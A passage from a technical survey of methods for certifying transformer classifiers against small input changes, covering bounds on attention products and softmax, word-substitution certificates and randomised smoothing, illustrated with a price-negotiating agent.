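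One of their two constructions blends the existing planes. Any mixture (1 − t)U₁ + tU₂, with t from 0 to 1, is also an upper bound with the same average gap. In the worked example, an equal mixture gives 3q + 2k − 5, which is 6.5 at the point where the original planes gave 5.5 and 7.5. t should be 0 if the critical input lies near that point and 1 if it lies on the other side of the box.

The other construction bounds the product with planes that touch a curved dome above it and a curved bowl below it. In the worked example, a touching plane parallel to one of the mixtures never lies below that mixture, so the domes add little. Consistent with this, blending did better on average in every experimental setting.

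Huang and colleagues trained classifiers with the same dimensions as the 2020 classifiers and tested 60 combinations of sentence and position on Yelp and 50 on SST. The table gives average certified radii, again measured as straight-line distances.

| Layers | Yelp: 2020 planes | Yelp: blended planes | SST: 2020 planes | SST: blended planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3065 | 0.3232 | 0.4657 | 0.4680 |
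| 2 | 0.2109 | 0.2213 | 0.3291 | 0.3362 |
| 3 | 0.1300 | 0.1415 | 0.2706 | 0.2786 |

The improvement is consistent but small, between 0.5% and 9%. At three layers, testing one radius took up to 100 seconds, compared with up to 21 for the fixed planes. Finding the certified radius took about 15 such tests. The figures for the 2020 planes differ from those in the earlier table because the networks and sentences are different.

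Liu and colleagues arrived at the same blended planes by another route, in a verifier called BuFFeT. The tightest combination of the two upper planes is whichever is lower at each point:

min(U₁, U₂) = U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂).

This surface has a crease, and carrying both sides of every crease through the network would take exponential time. But the only nonlinear part is now a ReLU, for which verifiers already have good relaxations. Replacing ReLU(z) with its linear lower bound αz gives the plane (1 − α)U₁ + αU₂. One version of BuFFeT sets each α to 0 or 1 by a quick rule for ReLUs, and the other optimises all the α values together.

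The tests covered ten models, five for each of the two datasets. Four of the five were classifiers with one, two, three and six layers, and the fifth was TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT with four layers. The six-layer classifiers have about 9.4 million parameters besides their embeddings. The tests gave each model 140 tasks, each of which changed a single word. At one layer the optimised version did about as well as the 2020 planes. At six layers it certified radii up to 3.6 times as large, and the quick rule up to 1.8 times. On TinyBERT the largest gain was about 2.7 times. Typical gains were smaller. In one of the 1,400 tasks the optimised version did worse than the fixed planes, since gradient descent doesn't always find the best setting.

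The product planes seem to account for only part of the problem. In a further test on the three-layer SST model, Liu and colleagues fixed the radius and measured the guaranteed lead of the correct label over the other. Optimising the product planes raised this lead by 0.46% on average. A tighter relaxation of softmax raised it by 1.18%, and the two together raised it by 1.61%.

The optimised version is slower. On the SST models, finding a certified radius with the 2020 planes took an average of 0.06 seconds for one-layer models and 11 seconds for six-layer models. With optimised planes, it took 6 seconds and 974 seconds (about 16 minutes) on two graphics processors. In one task that the fixed planes could not prove, the optimiser found a proof after about 800 steps.

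### Why depth is expensive

In the first layer, very few products have two varying factors. If one word in a 30-token sentence changes, 59 of the 900 attention scores involve that word. In 58 of them the other token is fixed, so the score is linear in the change. Only the word's score with itself multiplies two varying quantities. Attention then spreads the change to every position, as Huang and colleagues note, so from the second layer onwards all 900 scores are products of varying factors. This fits BuFFeT's results, where better planes made almost no difference with one layer and the most difference with six.

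The ranges also widen from layer to layer, as they do in a ReLU network, but products amplify the effect. A verifier that overestimates the ranges of both factors twofold in one layer makes a fourfold error on their products in the next.

Deeper networks could be more fragile, which might explain part of the fall in certified radius. The distance to the nearest label-changing word is some evidence against this, since it stays at about 1.0 to 1.1 on Yelp while the certified radius falls by 85%. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a point between words could change the label at a much shorter distance, and nobody has computed these networks' true radii.

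The rate of decline also varies between experiments. With the 2020 planes, going from one layer to three cut the average Yelp radius by a factor of 6.7 in the original experiments and 2.4 in those of Huang and colleagues. Across both tables, the radius shrinks most slowly with the blended planes on SST, by about 23% per layer. At that rate, a 96-layer network would have a certified radius of about nine trillionths, well below the rounding error of the 32-bit numbers in which networks often store their embeddings. Extrapolating from three layers to 96 is only illustrative, but even the most favourable trend in the two tables would give a radius far too small to be useful for a large language model.

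### Bounding several products together

All the methods above bound one operation at a time. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) examined how much this loosens the bounds and how much of the difficulty is inherent in the problem.

Ataei proved that finding the worst case of a single attention head is NP-hard even with two tokens, when every entry of both can vary within its own interval. The proof uses the maximum-cut problem, which asks how to divide the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Setting each entry to one end of its interval corresponds to choosing a group for each node, and the query-key product counts the links between the groups. The difficulty doesn't come from softmax, which with two tokens only turns a larger score into a larger output. If the query is fixed, an algorithm can find the exact worst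 case in polynomial time.

Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a bound within 0.5% of the output's range for every attention head whose score the input change can move by between about 1 and 2. Trained heads may be easier to bound than those constructed for the proof.

The rest of the looseness comes from treating operations separately, which means using the worst case for each product even when no single input can produce all those worst cases at once. Ataei's alternative puts the changes to the tokens, the attention weights and all their products into one matrix, with constraints that link them. An optimiser then bounds the whole head in a single calculation. The step from intervals to linear bounds gained precision in a similar way, by keeping track of how quantities are related.

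Ataei tested both approaches on all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from 2019, using five short prompts. With the query fixed, the exact worst case was available for comparison, and linear bound propagation had four to five times the error of the joint certificate. When the query could vary too, this ratio rose with the size of the change, from about 8 for changes of 0.1% of each token vector's length to 22 for changes of 1%. At 1%, the typical error of the linear bounds was more than twice the range over which the head's output moved, while the joint certificate's error was about a tenth of that range.

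Tuning the slopes of the linear bounds did not close the gap. On the heads for one of the prompts, 20 to 500 rounds of optimisation changed the typical ratio by less than 0.1%. The argument about the corners of the box explains why. Any plane above the product is off by at least 1 at the centre, whatever its tilt, and these errors add up across operations. BuFFeT and the blended planes of Huang and colleagues have the same limit.

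Ataei also studied how a change passes through a whole GPT-2 layer into a head of the next one. The curved part of the layer's response is what remains after subtracting the best linear approximation. The theory predicts that bounding each operation separately overestimates this part by a factor of at least 33 and typically 140, and the measured looseness of linear bounds followed these predictions closely. When the change is very small, the curved part is a minor share of the total, so the complete bound is less than 140 times too wide. But that share grows with the size of the change, and bounds for deep networks have to include the curved part at every layer.

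The joint certificate takes about 22 seconds for one attention head with five input tokens, while linear bounds take a few hundredths of a second at most. So far it covers single heads, and extending it through several layers is an open problem.

### What the simplifications leave unproved

The classifiers behind these radii differ from ordinary transformers in ways that make them easier to verify. The most important difference is in layer normalisation, which usually divides by the standard deviation, a step that is hard to bound. The standard deviation depends on the squared difference between each entry and the mean. If that difference can be positive or negative, the 2020 method's lower bound for its square is zero. When this happens to many entries, the lower bound on the standard deviation becomes very small, and dividing by it gives a very large upper bound.

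Treating each entry of a vector separately makes this much worse than necessary. If the vector can move by a total distance r, a verifier that bounds each entry separately allows every entry to move by r at once. For GPT-2 small, whose vectors have 768 entries, Ataei calculates that this overestimates the variance's second-order term by a factor of 767.

The 2020 classifiers therefore leave out the division. Restoring it cut the certified radius on Yelp, measured as a share of the distance to the nearest label-changing word, from 48% to 0.13% with one layer and from 14% to 0.016% with two. Accuracy with and without the division differed by at most one percentage point, so leaving it out seems to do little harm to accuracy when someone is training a small classifier. But the certificate holds only for the modified network. A firm that uses an existing language model to negotiate would have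 to retrain it without the division, and these experiments don't show how well a large model would work afterwards.

All the complete networks in these experiments were encoders with two possible labels. The planes also apply to a decoder, because its attention uses the same products, but verifying a decoder takes far more comparisons of scores. A two-label classifier requires only one. Proving that a decoder's most likely next token stays the same, with a vocabulary of 50,000, takes 49,999 comparisons, and as many again for each further token of the reply.

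For a negotiation, the most important restriction is that only one word can change. The 2020 paper also reported results for two changed words in sentences of up to 16 tokens. The average certified radius at three layers was 0.035 on Yelp and 0.083 on SST, about half the one-word figures. Huang and colleagues left out experiments with more than three changed words because the radii would have been too small to compare methods. Single-word certificates for all 16 positions do not cover simultaneous changes to any of the 120 pairs of positions. A buyer who rephrases a 16-token message may change all 16 tokens, and may also make the message longer, which none of these certificates allow for.

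## Bounding softmax, and the effect of input length

Once a verifier has bounded the products of queries and keys, it has an interval for every attention score. Softmax then turns the scores into weights that share one denominator, so each weight depends on every score. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, raising the third score to 2 cuts the first token's weight from 0.67 to 0.42, even though its own score is still 2. For a softmax over 1,000 tokens, the verifier has to bound a function of 1,000 inputs, compared with two for a product.

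### Splitting softmax into simpler steps

The 2020 verifier and DeepT split softmax into exponentials, a sum and a reciprocal, and bound each step with straight lines. An example with two tokens shows how much precision this loses. For one of the tokens, let x be the other token's score minus its own, so that its weight is 1/(1 + eˣ). If x lies between −2 and 2, the weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88, and at x = 0 it is 0.5.

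An upper bound on the weight requires a lower bound on eˣ. The straight line that these methods use gives 0.74 at x = 0, where eˣ is 1, so the denominator is at least 1.74. The reciprocal of 1.74 is 0.58, which would still be a good bound. But these methods also bound the reciprocal from above with a straight line, which has to cover every denominator from 1 to 8.4. At 1.74 that line gives 0.91, which is worse than the constant bound of 0.88 that holds for every x in the range.

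Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, replaced some of the lines with curves. The exponential curves upwards, so it can serve as its own lower bound, and only the reciprocal needs a line. This lowers the upper bound at x = 0 to 0.79. The weight can also be written as e to the power −log(1 + eˣ). Here log(1 + eˣ) also curves upwards, so it can serve as its own bound, and only the outer exponential needs a line above it. This lowers the upper bound to 0.67. Wei and colleagues proved that the second upper bound is at least as tight as the first for any number of tokens. For the lower bounds, they proved the same only for two tokens.

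Bound propagation can't carry curves from layer to layer, so they used planes that touch the curved bounds at the middle of the score intervals. They tested these planes on attention networks that classify handwritten digits, using 500 images and letting every pixel change by up to about 2% of its range. On the medium-sized network, the share of images certified rose from 30.0% with the old linear bounds to 71.6% with the planes. On a transformer that classifies film reviews, the gain was at most 2.2 percentage points, and there was none for the two smallest changes to the embeddings.

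### Bounding softmax in one step

In *GaLileo* (2024), Zhang, Shen and colleagues directly enclosed each weight between two planes, without splitting softmax. This is difficult because a weight can curve upwards, downwards or both ways as each score varies. Treating every combination separately would mean up to 3³² cases, or nearly two quadrillion, for a sentence of 32 tokens.

GaLileo avoids this by using the fact that a token's weight rises with its own score and falls as any other score rises. The weight is therefore highest when the token's own score is at the top of its interval and all the others are at the bottom. The upper plane touches the weight at that corner, and the lower plane at the opposite corner. The slope in each direction depends only on how the weight changes along one edge of the box, so the number of cases grows linearly with the number of tokens. In the two-token example,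 the upper plane also gives 0.67 at x = 0.

On three-layer classifiers for film reviews, GaLileo's certified radii were 3% to 7% larger than those of the 2020 verifier, in about the same time. With six layers, they were 17% to 34% larger. On six-layer Yelp classifiers, the gain ranged from 45% to 122%. At twelve layers, the better softmax bound did little to offset the effect of depth. For the narrowest film-review model, the average radius with GaLileo was 0.337 at three layers, 0.111 at six and 0.0047 at twelve.

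### The exact minimum over a box of scores

These relaxations all bound the attention weights before accounting for how they affect the output. But a verifier that works backwards from the output already has a coefficient for each token, which is a guaranteed lower limit on how much one unit of attention to that token adds to the correct label's lead. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) shows how to use these coefficients to solve the softmax step exactly.

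Suppose there are K tokens with coefficients c₁ to c_K, and each score can lie anywhere in its own interval. Writing y for the exponential of a score, the quantity to minimise is

(c₁y₁ + … + c_K y_K) / (y₁ + … + y_K).

This is an average of the coefficients in which token j has weight yⱼ. If only one y varies, the average becomes (cy + A)/(y + D), where c is that token's coefficient and A and D are sums over the other tokens. Its derivative is (cD − A)/(y + D)², whose sign doesn't depend on y. The average therefore always rises, always falls or stays constant as y grows, so it is lowest at one end of y's interval. Moving each token's y in turn to the end that gives the lower average leads to a corner of the box, where every score is at the top or bottom of its interval.

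A box for 49 tokens has 2⁴⁹ corners, about 560 trillion, but sorting the tokens by coefficient rules out nearly all of these corners. Let ρ be the minimum. A token whose coefficient is below ρ must have its highest possible score, because giving it more weight would pull the average down further. A token whose coefficient is above ρ must have its lowest possible score. With the coefficients in increasing order, the first m tokens therefore have their highest scores and the rest have their lowest, for some m from 0 to K. That leaves K + 1 candidates, which a program can evaluate in one pass by keeping running totals.

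Take three tokens with coefficients 0, 1 and 2, and let each y lie between 1 and 2. The four candidates are

- m = 0: (0·1 + 1·1 + 2·1)/3 = 1
- m = 1: (0·2 + 1·1 + 2·1)/4 = 0.75
- m = 2: (0·2 + 1·2 + 2·1)/5 = 0.8
- m = 3: (0·2 + 1·2 + 2·2)/6 = 1

and the minimum is 0.75.

Using intervals for the weights gives a looser lower bound on the average. Each weight can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5, so a verifier that treats the weights separately uses 0.2 for the second and third tokens and gets 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. Requiring the weights to sum to one raises this to 0.7, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. No scores in the box produce those weights, because the largest weight is 2.5 times the smallest and the y values can differ by a factor of at most 2. If a seller's agent quotes 59.28 plus this average, the exact minimum proves that the price is at least 60.03 and so stays above a threshold of 60. The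 two looser bounds give minimum prices of 59.88 and 59.98, which are too low to prove this.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi also proved that no sound method can improve on this result if it receives only the coefficients and a separate interval for each score. Every point in the box is consistent with that information, including the one that gives 0.75, so a method that reported a minimum of 0.76 would be wrong whenever an input produced the scores at that point.

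### Certified rates on images

Rezazadeh and Davoodi built the exact step into CROWN, a widely used program that propagates linear bounds, and tested it on small image classifiers with one layer of attention. These networks treat each square patch of an image as a token. Every pixel could change by up to the stated radius, on a scale from 0 to 1, so all the tokens varied at once. The rates below count only images that the network classified correctly before any change.

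| Task | Tokens | Radius | CROWN | CROWN with exact softmax step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 1 | 16 | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| Digits 0 and 1 | 16 | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| Digits 0 and 1 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| Digits 0 and 1 | 49 | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits | 16 | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| All ten digits | 16 | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The increase from 20.3% to 77.8% shows that the softmax relaxation was the main obstacle in that setting. With ten digits, the correct label must outscore nine others instead of one, and the exact step certifies only 1.2% of images at the same radius.

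The gains were smaller on complete transformer blocks, in which a feed-forward network follows the attention step. For Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the verifier used the better of the CROWN bound and the new one for each competing label. Compared with CROWN alone, this raised the share of images certified from 45.6% to 48.4% at radius 0.01, from 5.6% to 14.0% at 0.02, and from zero to 5.8% at 0.03. Misclassified images counted as failures, and the network's ordinary accuracy was 70.8%. These runs used floating-point arithmetic without rigorous control of rounding, but every certified lead at radius 0.02 was at least 0.0001, so rounding probably didn't change any verdict.

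Branch and bound could in principle recover what separate intervals lose, since splitting the inputs into smaller regions narrows the range of scores that can occur together. Rezazadeh and Davoodi gave a branch-and-bound verifier up to 600 seconds for each of 48 problems on attention blocks with only four tokens. It certified 50.0% of the 24 problems with shorter vectors, taking 268 seconds on average, and 29.2% of the 24 with longer vectors, taking 395 seconds. It returned "unknown" on 25 of the 48 problems and failed with an error on the other four. The exact softmax step certified 62.5% of the problems with shorter vectors and 50.0% of those with longer ones, in about 0.04 seconds per problem.

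The exact step wasn't always the best choice. On a block with several attention heads, a version of CROWN that tunes its slopes certified 41.0% of problems at radius 0.03, compared with 33.7% for the exact step. At radius 0.05, the exact step certified more, 16.3% compared with 6.7%.

### What separate intervals leave out

Scores often move together because all the scores in one softmax share the same query. Suppose every input change in the three-token example shifts all three scores by the same amount. The weights then stay at one third each, so the average is always 1. The exact minimum over the box is still 0.75, because the box contains combinations of scores that never occur.

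*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps these correlations by writing every score as a polynomial in the same variables. Shared terms then cancel when one score is subtracted from another. If the difference never changes sign, one of the two tokens always receives more attention. In the first layer of a small synthetic model, the number of cases where this method certified the most-attended token matched the number where an extensive search found no counterexample. CROWN's certification rate was 28 percentage points lower on average.

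The paper also examines two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small that earlier research had identified as detecting repeated words. On 60 sentences containing a repeated name, it allows every coordinate of every token's embedding to change by up to 0.0005. For one head, it proves that the most-attended token stays the same in all 60 cases. For the other, it proves this in only 1.7% of cases. Even changes two to four times as large cover only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, by the paper's calibration. Beyond the first layer, the reported results rely on an error estimate from sampled inputs, enlarged by a safety factor, so they are not proofs for every input. The paper also gives a looser formula that would make them hold for every input.

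A token's score and its value are also linked, because both depend on the same embedding. Suppose one token has a y between 1 and 2 and adds v, also between 1 and 2, to the output per unit of attention. A second token has y = 1 and adds nothing, so the output is yv/(y + 1). If y and v are bounded by separate intervals, the minimum is 0.5, at y = 1 and v = 1. But if every change that raises the token's score lowers its value, so that v = 3 − y, the true minimum is 0.67.

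Ataei proved that better use of the intervals cannot remove this kind of error. Any bound that uses only score intervals and value ranges has cases where its error shrinks no faster than the change to the input. The change in the output shrinks at the same rate, so the error stays a fixed share of it. On GPT-2 small, such a bound had a typical error of 21% of the output's range when each token vector could change by 0.1% of its length, and 27% at 1%. Linear bounds were better at 0.1%, with an error of 8%, but far worse at 1%. Only the joint certificate, which links scores to values, had a small error at both sizes.

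Linking them takes a lot of computation. The typical time for one GPT-2 head rose from 22 seconds with five tokens to 115 with nine and 382 with thirteen. The certificate's central matrix has about 193 rows per token, so for 4,096 tokens it would have about 790,000 rows and take up about five terabytes in double precision. Ataei describes a sparser version that grows only in proportion to the number of tokens and keeps the same theoretical guarantee, but has not measured how much accuracy it loses.

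Some of the remaining looseness comes from outside the softmax. In a tiny example with one softmax, Rezazadeh and Davoodi found that 77% of the error left after the exact step came from bounding the values separately from the scores. The feed-forward network that follows attention adds further error.

### Certified rates as inputs get longer

Rezazadeh and Davoodi also varied the number of tokens in synthetic attention problems, testing 600 problems at each length with a radius of 0.02. The table compares their exact step with the bounds of Wei and colleagues. The last two columns give the correct answer's average lead under the strongest attack found and the average lead that the exact step could guarantee.

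| Tokens | Certified, Wei and colleagues | Certified, exact step | Lead under attack | Guaranteed lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.8% | 18.0% | 0.254 | −0.202 |
| 8 | 2.3% | 5.3% | 0.161 | −0.337 |
| 16 | 0% | 0.7% | 0.093 | −0.428 |
| 32 | 0% | 0% | 0.066 | −0.466 |
| 64 | 0% | 0% | 0.031 | −0.509 |
| 128 | 0% | 0% | 0.011 | −0.532 |

The certified rate falls to zero by 32 tokens, but the bounds don't become much looser. The gap between the last two columns grows only from 0.456 to 0.543. About three quarters of the decline in the guaranteed lead comes from the shrinking lead under attack. At 128 tokens that lead is close to zero on average, so many of the problems probably have real counterexamples, and no sound verifier could certify those problems.

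Ataei supports this reading with a proof that when scores change, the absolute changes in the weights sum to at most half the difference between the largest and smallest score change. If no score moves by more than 0.1, the weights therefore change by at most 0.1 in total, regardless of the number of tokens. The softmax step is also fast. A similar sorting method of Ataei's handled a million tokens in 1.4 seconds once it had the score intervals, but computing those intervals is slow. In one complete image block, the exact softmax step took 0.0002 of the 1.13 seconds per image, and nearly all the rest went into computing the bounds around it.

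The lead probably shrinks because attention spreads out. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) explains that with bounded scores, softmax has to distribute its weight over more tokens as the input grows, so each one contributes less. If all scores lie between 0 and 5, a single token can get at most 94% of the attention among ten tokens, 13% among 1,000, and 3.5% among 4,096. Training can counteract this by making the scores larger, but doubling the scores also doubles how much they change when the input changes.

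Other experiments show no such fall with length. In the digit classifiers, the networks with 49 tokens had higher certified rates than those with 16. Both used the same images, so each token in the 49-token networks depended on 16 pixels instead of 49, which may have kept the individual scores from moving as far. On three-layer Yelp classifiers, GaLileo's average certified radius for one changed word was 0.178 in sentences of 9 to 16 words, 0.167 for 17 to 24 words and 0.218 for 25 to 32. The radius did not decline steadily, though with ten sentences in each group the differences may be chance.

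The number of words that change has a much clearer effect. In GaLileo's tests, the most sensitive words in a sentence varied together. Going from two words to five cut the average radius by more than two thirds on both datasets, from 0.149 to 0.047 on film reviews and from 0.070 to 0.022 on Yelp.

For a negotiating agent that reads thousands of tokens, the share the buyer controls may therefore matter more than the total. Suppose 4,000 tokens all have equal scores and 400 of them are the buyer's. If one of the buyer's scores rises by 1, that token's weight goes from 0.025% to 0.068%, which hardly affects the output. If all 400 rise by 1, the buyer's share of the attention goes from 10% to 23%. So a certificate for one changed word could remain useful in a long conversation. The synthetic results don't prove that certifying a whole message from the buyer is impossible, since they come from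 artificial problems with crude score intervals. The better results don't show that it is possible either, because the image networks had at most 49 tokens and the sentences at most 32 words.

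## Certificates for changes of words and tokens

Verifiers prove properties of regions of embedding space, but a buyer can only send text, and almost no point in such a region corresponds to text. A certificate for a region therefore helps against a buyer only if the region contains other messages the buyer might send.

### Balls that contain no other word

Zhang and colleagues, who certified attention heads in GPT-2, also measured the distances between the vectors for the 30,522 tokens in the vocabulary of BERT-tiny, a two-layer version of BERT. Even the two closest tokens differ by 0.030 in at least one coordinate. In one experiment, every coordinate of every token in a film-review sentence could change by up to 0.002, and the method certified BERT-tiny's label for 95 of 100 sentences, again relying on an error estimate from sampled inputs. Changes this small cannot turn one token into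 another, so for a person typing text, each certificate covers only one sentence and gives no more information than running the model once on that sentence. The certificates are meant for attackers who can change the vectors directly.

At the same radius, GPT-2 small kept its most likely next token in 45 of 50 cases when the comparison included only the 20 most likely tokens, and in 20 of 50 when it included the whole vocabulary.

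Larger balls have the opposite problem. Suppose the embedding of "accept" is at (0, 0), "agree" is at (1, 0) and "refuse" is at (0, 0.8). This arrangement is plausible because words that occur in similar sentences, as "accept" and "refuse" do, tend to get similar embeddings. Any ball around "accept" that reaches "agree" also contains "refuse", so a classifier that distinguishes acceptances from refusals will fail the test even if it treats "accept" and "agree" alike.

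And no ball, whatever its size, contains a paraphrase of a different length, such as "Is 55 OK?" for "Would you take 55?"

Zhang and colleagues also tried a region with a more useful shape, which contains five paraphrases with the same number of tokens and every blend of them. This region was up to 3,500 times as wide as the small balls, but its certificates cover only BERT-tiny's first attention layer. Depending on the group of paraphrases, the most-attended token provably stayed the same in 43% to 57% of cases for one head and in 0% to 57% for the other.

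### Lists of interchangeable words

Since the vocabulary is finite, a verifier could run the model on every sentence that the permitted changes produce, but this is practical only when there are few such sentences. If each of ten positions can hold any of five interchangeable words, there are 5¹⁰ sentences, or about 10 million. A small classifier that handles 10,000 sentences per second would need 16 minutes, while a language model that takes one second per sentence would need almost four months. With twenty such positions, there are 95 trillion sentences. Feng and Stiller could test their language models exhaustively because their template had only four slots.

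A ball can replace the list if all the interchangeable words lie close together. Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, trained the embeddings to make this happen. For each pair of words at distance d, they minimised

αd if the words are related, and max(0, m − d) if they are not.

The first expression pulls related words together, and the second pushes unrelated words apart until the distance between them reaches m. In the main experiment α was 1,000 and m was 1, so the pull was very strong. They then froze the embeddings and trained a transformer on top of them.

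The task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, given a sentence about their job, education and family. A fair model should give the same answer if "male" becomes "female". After training, each of these words was among the other's 50 nearest neighbours, all of which lay within a distance of 0.0003 from the word. For each sentence, a zonotope verifier searched for the largest radius it could certify when every word's embedding could change at once. If that radius was at least 0.0003, the certificate covered every combination of the gendered words.

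With eight transformer blocks, 45 of 50 sentences passed. Their certified radii were all below 0.001, while the embedding values ranged from about −1.7 to 1.7. The proofs succeeded because training had given the gendered words almost identical embeddings. With ten blocks, only 6 of 50 sentences passed, although both models were 88% accurate. The deeper model may be less fair, or its bounds may be looser. A three-block model that detects abusive comments was 95% accurate and passed on 25 of 50 sentences.

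These transformers are deep by the standards of verification but very narrow. Each embedding has eight numbers, compared with 768 in GPT-2 small, and each block has fewer than a thousand parameters. Chen and colleagues left out BERT because verifying it was intractable.

A seller could use the same method to pull "accept", "agree" and "deal" together, but someone would have to choose those words and keep the list up to date. A word's nearest neighbours are also not always the intended ones. In the abuse detector, they included word fragments and ordinary words such as "monkey". The method cannot be used on prices, because an agent has to distinguish 58 from 62.

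### Boxes around whole sentences

Paraphrases can also differ in length and word order. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) handle this in *NLP verification* by turning each sentence into a single vector, whatever its length. They generate variants of a sentence with typing errors, replaced words and complete rephrasings, embed them all, and find the smallest box that contains the resulting vectors. A verifier then checks whether a classifier gives the same label to every point in the box.

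This method produced safeNLP, a benchmark in the annual verification competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes the benchmark's two classifiers. One recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, and the other recognises medical questions. A language model called Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into a vector of 30 numbers. The verified network passes these through 128 hidden units and outputs two scores. It has about 4,000 parameters and no attention. The benchmark contains 1,080 boxes, and a verifier gets 20 seconds for each.

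The verifier proves that every vector in a box gets the right label, but no proof covers which sentences Sentence-BERT maps into that box. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch between vectors and sentences the embedding gap. A box in 30 dimensions has about a billion corners, and usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors inside it correspond to sentences.

Smaller regions are easier to verify but contain fewer new paraphrases. Halving the width of a 30-dimensional box in every dimension divides its volume by about a billion. In Casadio and colleagues' experiments, boxes around real variants were easier to verify and contained more new paraphrases than plain balls, partly because of their size and partly because of their shape. Training the classifier against the worst points in these boxes made more of them verifiable without reducing the number of new paraphrases they contained.

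The box can also include sentences that don't belong there. In one example, a language model was asked to rephrase a question about whether the other party was human, and it instead asked whether the other party enjoys conversation. If the new question's embedding falls inside the verified box, the proof guarantees that the classifier will get it wrong. A negotiating agent would have the same problem if "I'd take it at 60" and "I'd never take it at 60" were in the same box.

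The developers of safeNLP suggest using verified classifiers as filters in front of larger systems. A seller could use one to filter out requests for a price below 60, but a request that Sentence-BERT placed outside the verified boxes might still get through.

### Insertions and deletions in a one-layer decoder

A verifier can avoid the embedding gap by working from the text edits themselves. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2024) presents ARC-Tran, a verifier that does this. The user specifies which edits are allowed and how many times, for example deleting "to" or "the" once and replacing "movie" with "film" once.

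Deleting a word changes the position, and therefore the position vector, of every later word. In "to the movie", the word "the" normally enters the network as its own embedding plus the vector for position 2. If "to" is deleted, "the" gets the vector for position 1 instead. ARC-Tran keeps the word embedding and position vector separate until each word's final position is determined.

The verifier also has to avoid checking every edited text individually. It can do this because an attention head with a fixed query can compute its weighted average one token at a time. Suppose the exponentials of the first two scores are 1 and 3, and the values are 10 and 20. The average is (10 + 60)/4 = 17.5. Starting at 10 and moving three quarters of the way to 20 gives the same result, because the second token has three quarters of the total weight so far. The verifier therefore only needs to carry forward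 the running total of the exponentials and the running average of the values. At each position, ARC-Tran groups the partly edited texts by which edits they have used and keeps one set of intervals for each group. Many texts share the same intervals, which saves time but loses some precision.

The experiment used a one-layer decoder with two attention heads to classify film-review sentences as positive or negative. It allowed up to two repeated words and up to two synonyms. The permitted versions of each sentence were few enough to check completely, so the last column of the table gives the true share of sentences that the model classified correctly in every version.

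| Training method | Accuracy on original text | Certified | Correct in every version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.90% | 9.06% | 63.32% |
| With random edits added | 80.51% | 8.95% | 67.33% |
| With adversarial edits added | 79.79% | 14.22% | 71.22% |
| With ARC-Tran's bounds | 79.19% | 64.80% | 72.71% |

The ordinary model was robust on 63% of sentences, but the verifier could prove this for only 9%. Training with the verifier's own bounds reduced that gap from 54 percentage points to 8 and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one point. This suggests that training a model for verification can make it far easier to certify. A language model that a firm buys ready-made would not have had such training.

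The method can handle deletions, but the experiment didn't test them, and the network it used had no layer normalisation. The equivalence behind the method holds for one layer, but in a deeper decoder each token's key and value would depend on all the tokens before it.

### Certificates from a majority vote

Randomised smoothing uses statistics instead of bounding the network. It makes many randomly altered copies of a message, classifies each copy with the model, and takes the most common answer. Because it needs only the answers, it works with models whose parameters are secret.

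In the simplest version, each copy keeps s of the message's n words and masks the rest. Suppose a buyer changes d words. Whenever all the changed words are masked, the copy is the same as it would have been without the change, so the model's answer is the same too. The share of votes for any answer can therefore change by at most the probability that some changed word stays visible:

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s),

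where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words out of n.

In a 20-word message with four words visible in each copy, changing one word can shift the vote by at most 20 percentage points, changing two by 37 and changing three by 51. If 95% of all possible copies lead to "refusal", that answer keeps at least 58% of the vote after any two changes, which is still a majority. After three changes, the guaranteed share is only 44%, so the certified radius is two words.

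Nobody can try every possible copy, so the 95% has to be estimated from a sample. If 950 of 1,000 sampled copies give "refusal", the true share is at least about 94%, with 95% confidence. That is still enough to certify two words, but the certificate now has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. Casadio and colleagues give 0.01% as the typical error rate for probabilistic verifiers. At that rate, the same sample gives a lower limit of about 92%, which also certifies two words. The lower error rate is useful in a long negotiation, because ten independent certificates that each had a 5% chance of error would have a 40% chance of including at least one wrong one.

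This is consistent with the result that a sound verifier with only query access needs almost as many queries as there are inputs. Smoothing accepts a small chance of error, and it certifies the voting procedure instead of the original model, which may still change its answer when a single word changes. A seller who wants the guarantee has to run the vote on every message, which takes perhaps a thousand model calls each time.

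Voting also requires answers that can be counted, such as the labels "accept", "refuse" and "counter-offer". Two freely written replies will rarely be identical, so the certificate would cover the agent's choice of label but not the wording of its reply.

Masking preserves the message's length, so it does not cover insertions or deletions. Randomly deleting words does cover them, because messages of different lengths can become identical once the words that differ are deleted. If each word is deleted with 90% probability and a label gets 95% of the vote, that label provably keeps its majority after any five insertions, deletions or substitutions.

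The classifier then has to work with a tenth of the text, which is easier for long messages than short ones. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) therefore raise the deletion rate with the length of the text. They tested the method on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with more than 100 million parameters, on tasks that included detecting spam and unreliable news. Each certificate used 4,000 altered copies. Compared with earlier methods, the average certified radius rose by more than 50%, and the number of texts covered by a typical certificate rose by a factor of up to 10³⁰. That factor corresponds to only about five more edits, because with roughly 50,000 possible tokens and a text of a few hundred, each further edit multiplies the number of covered texts by several million.

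### CluCERT and ChatGPT

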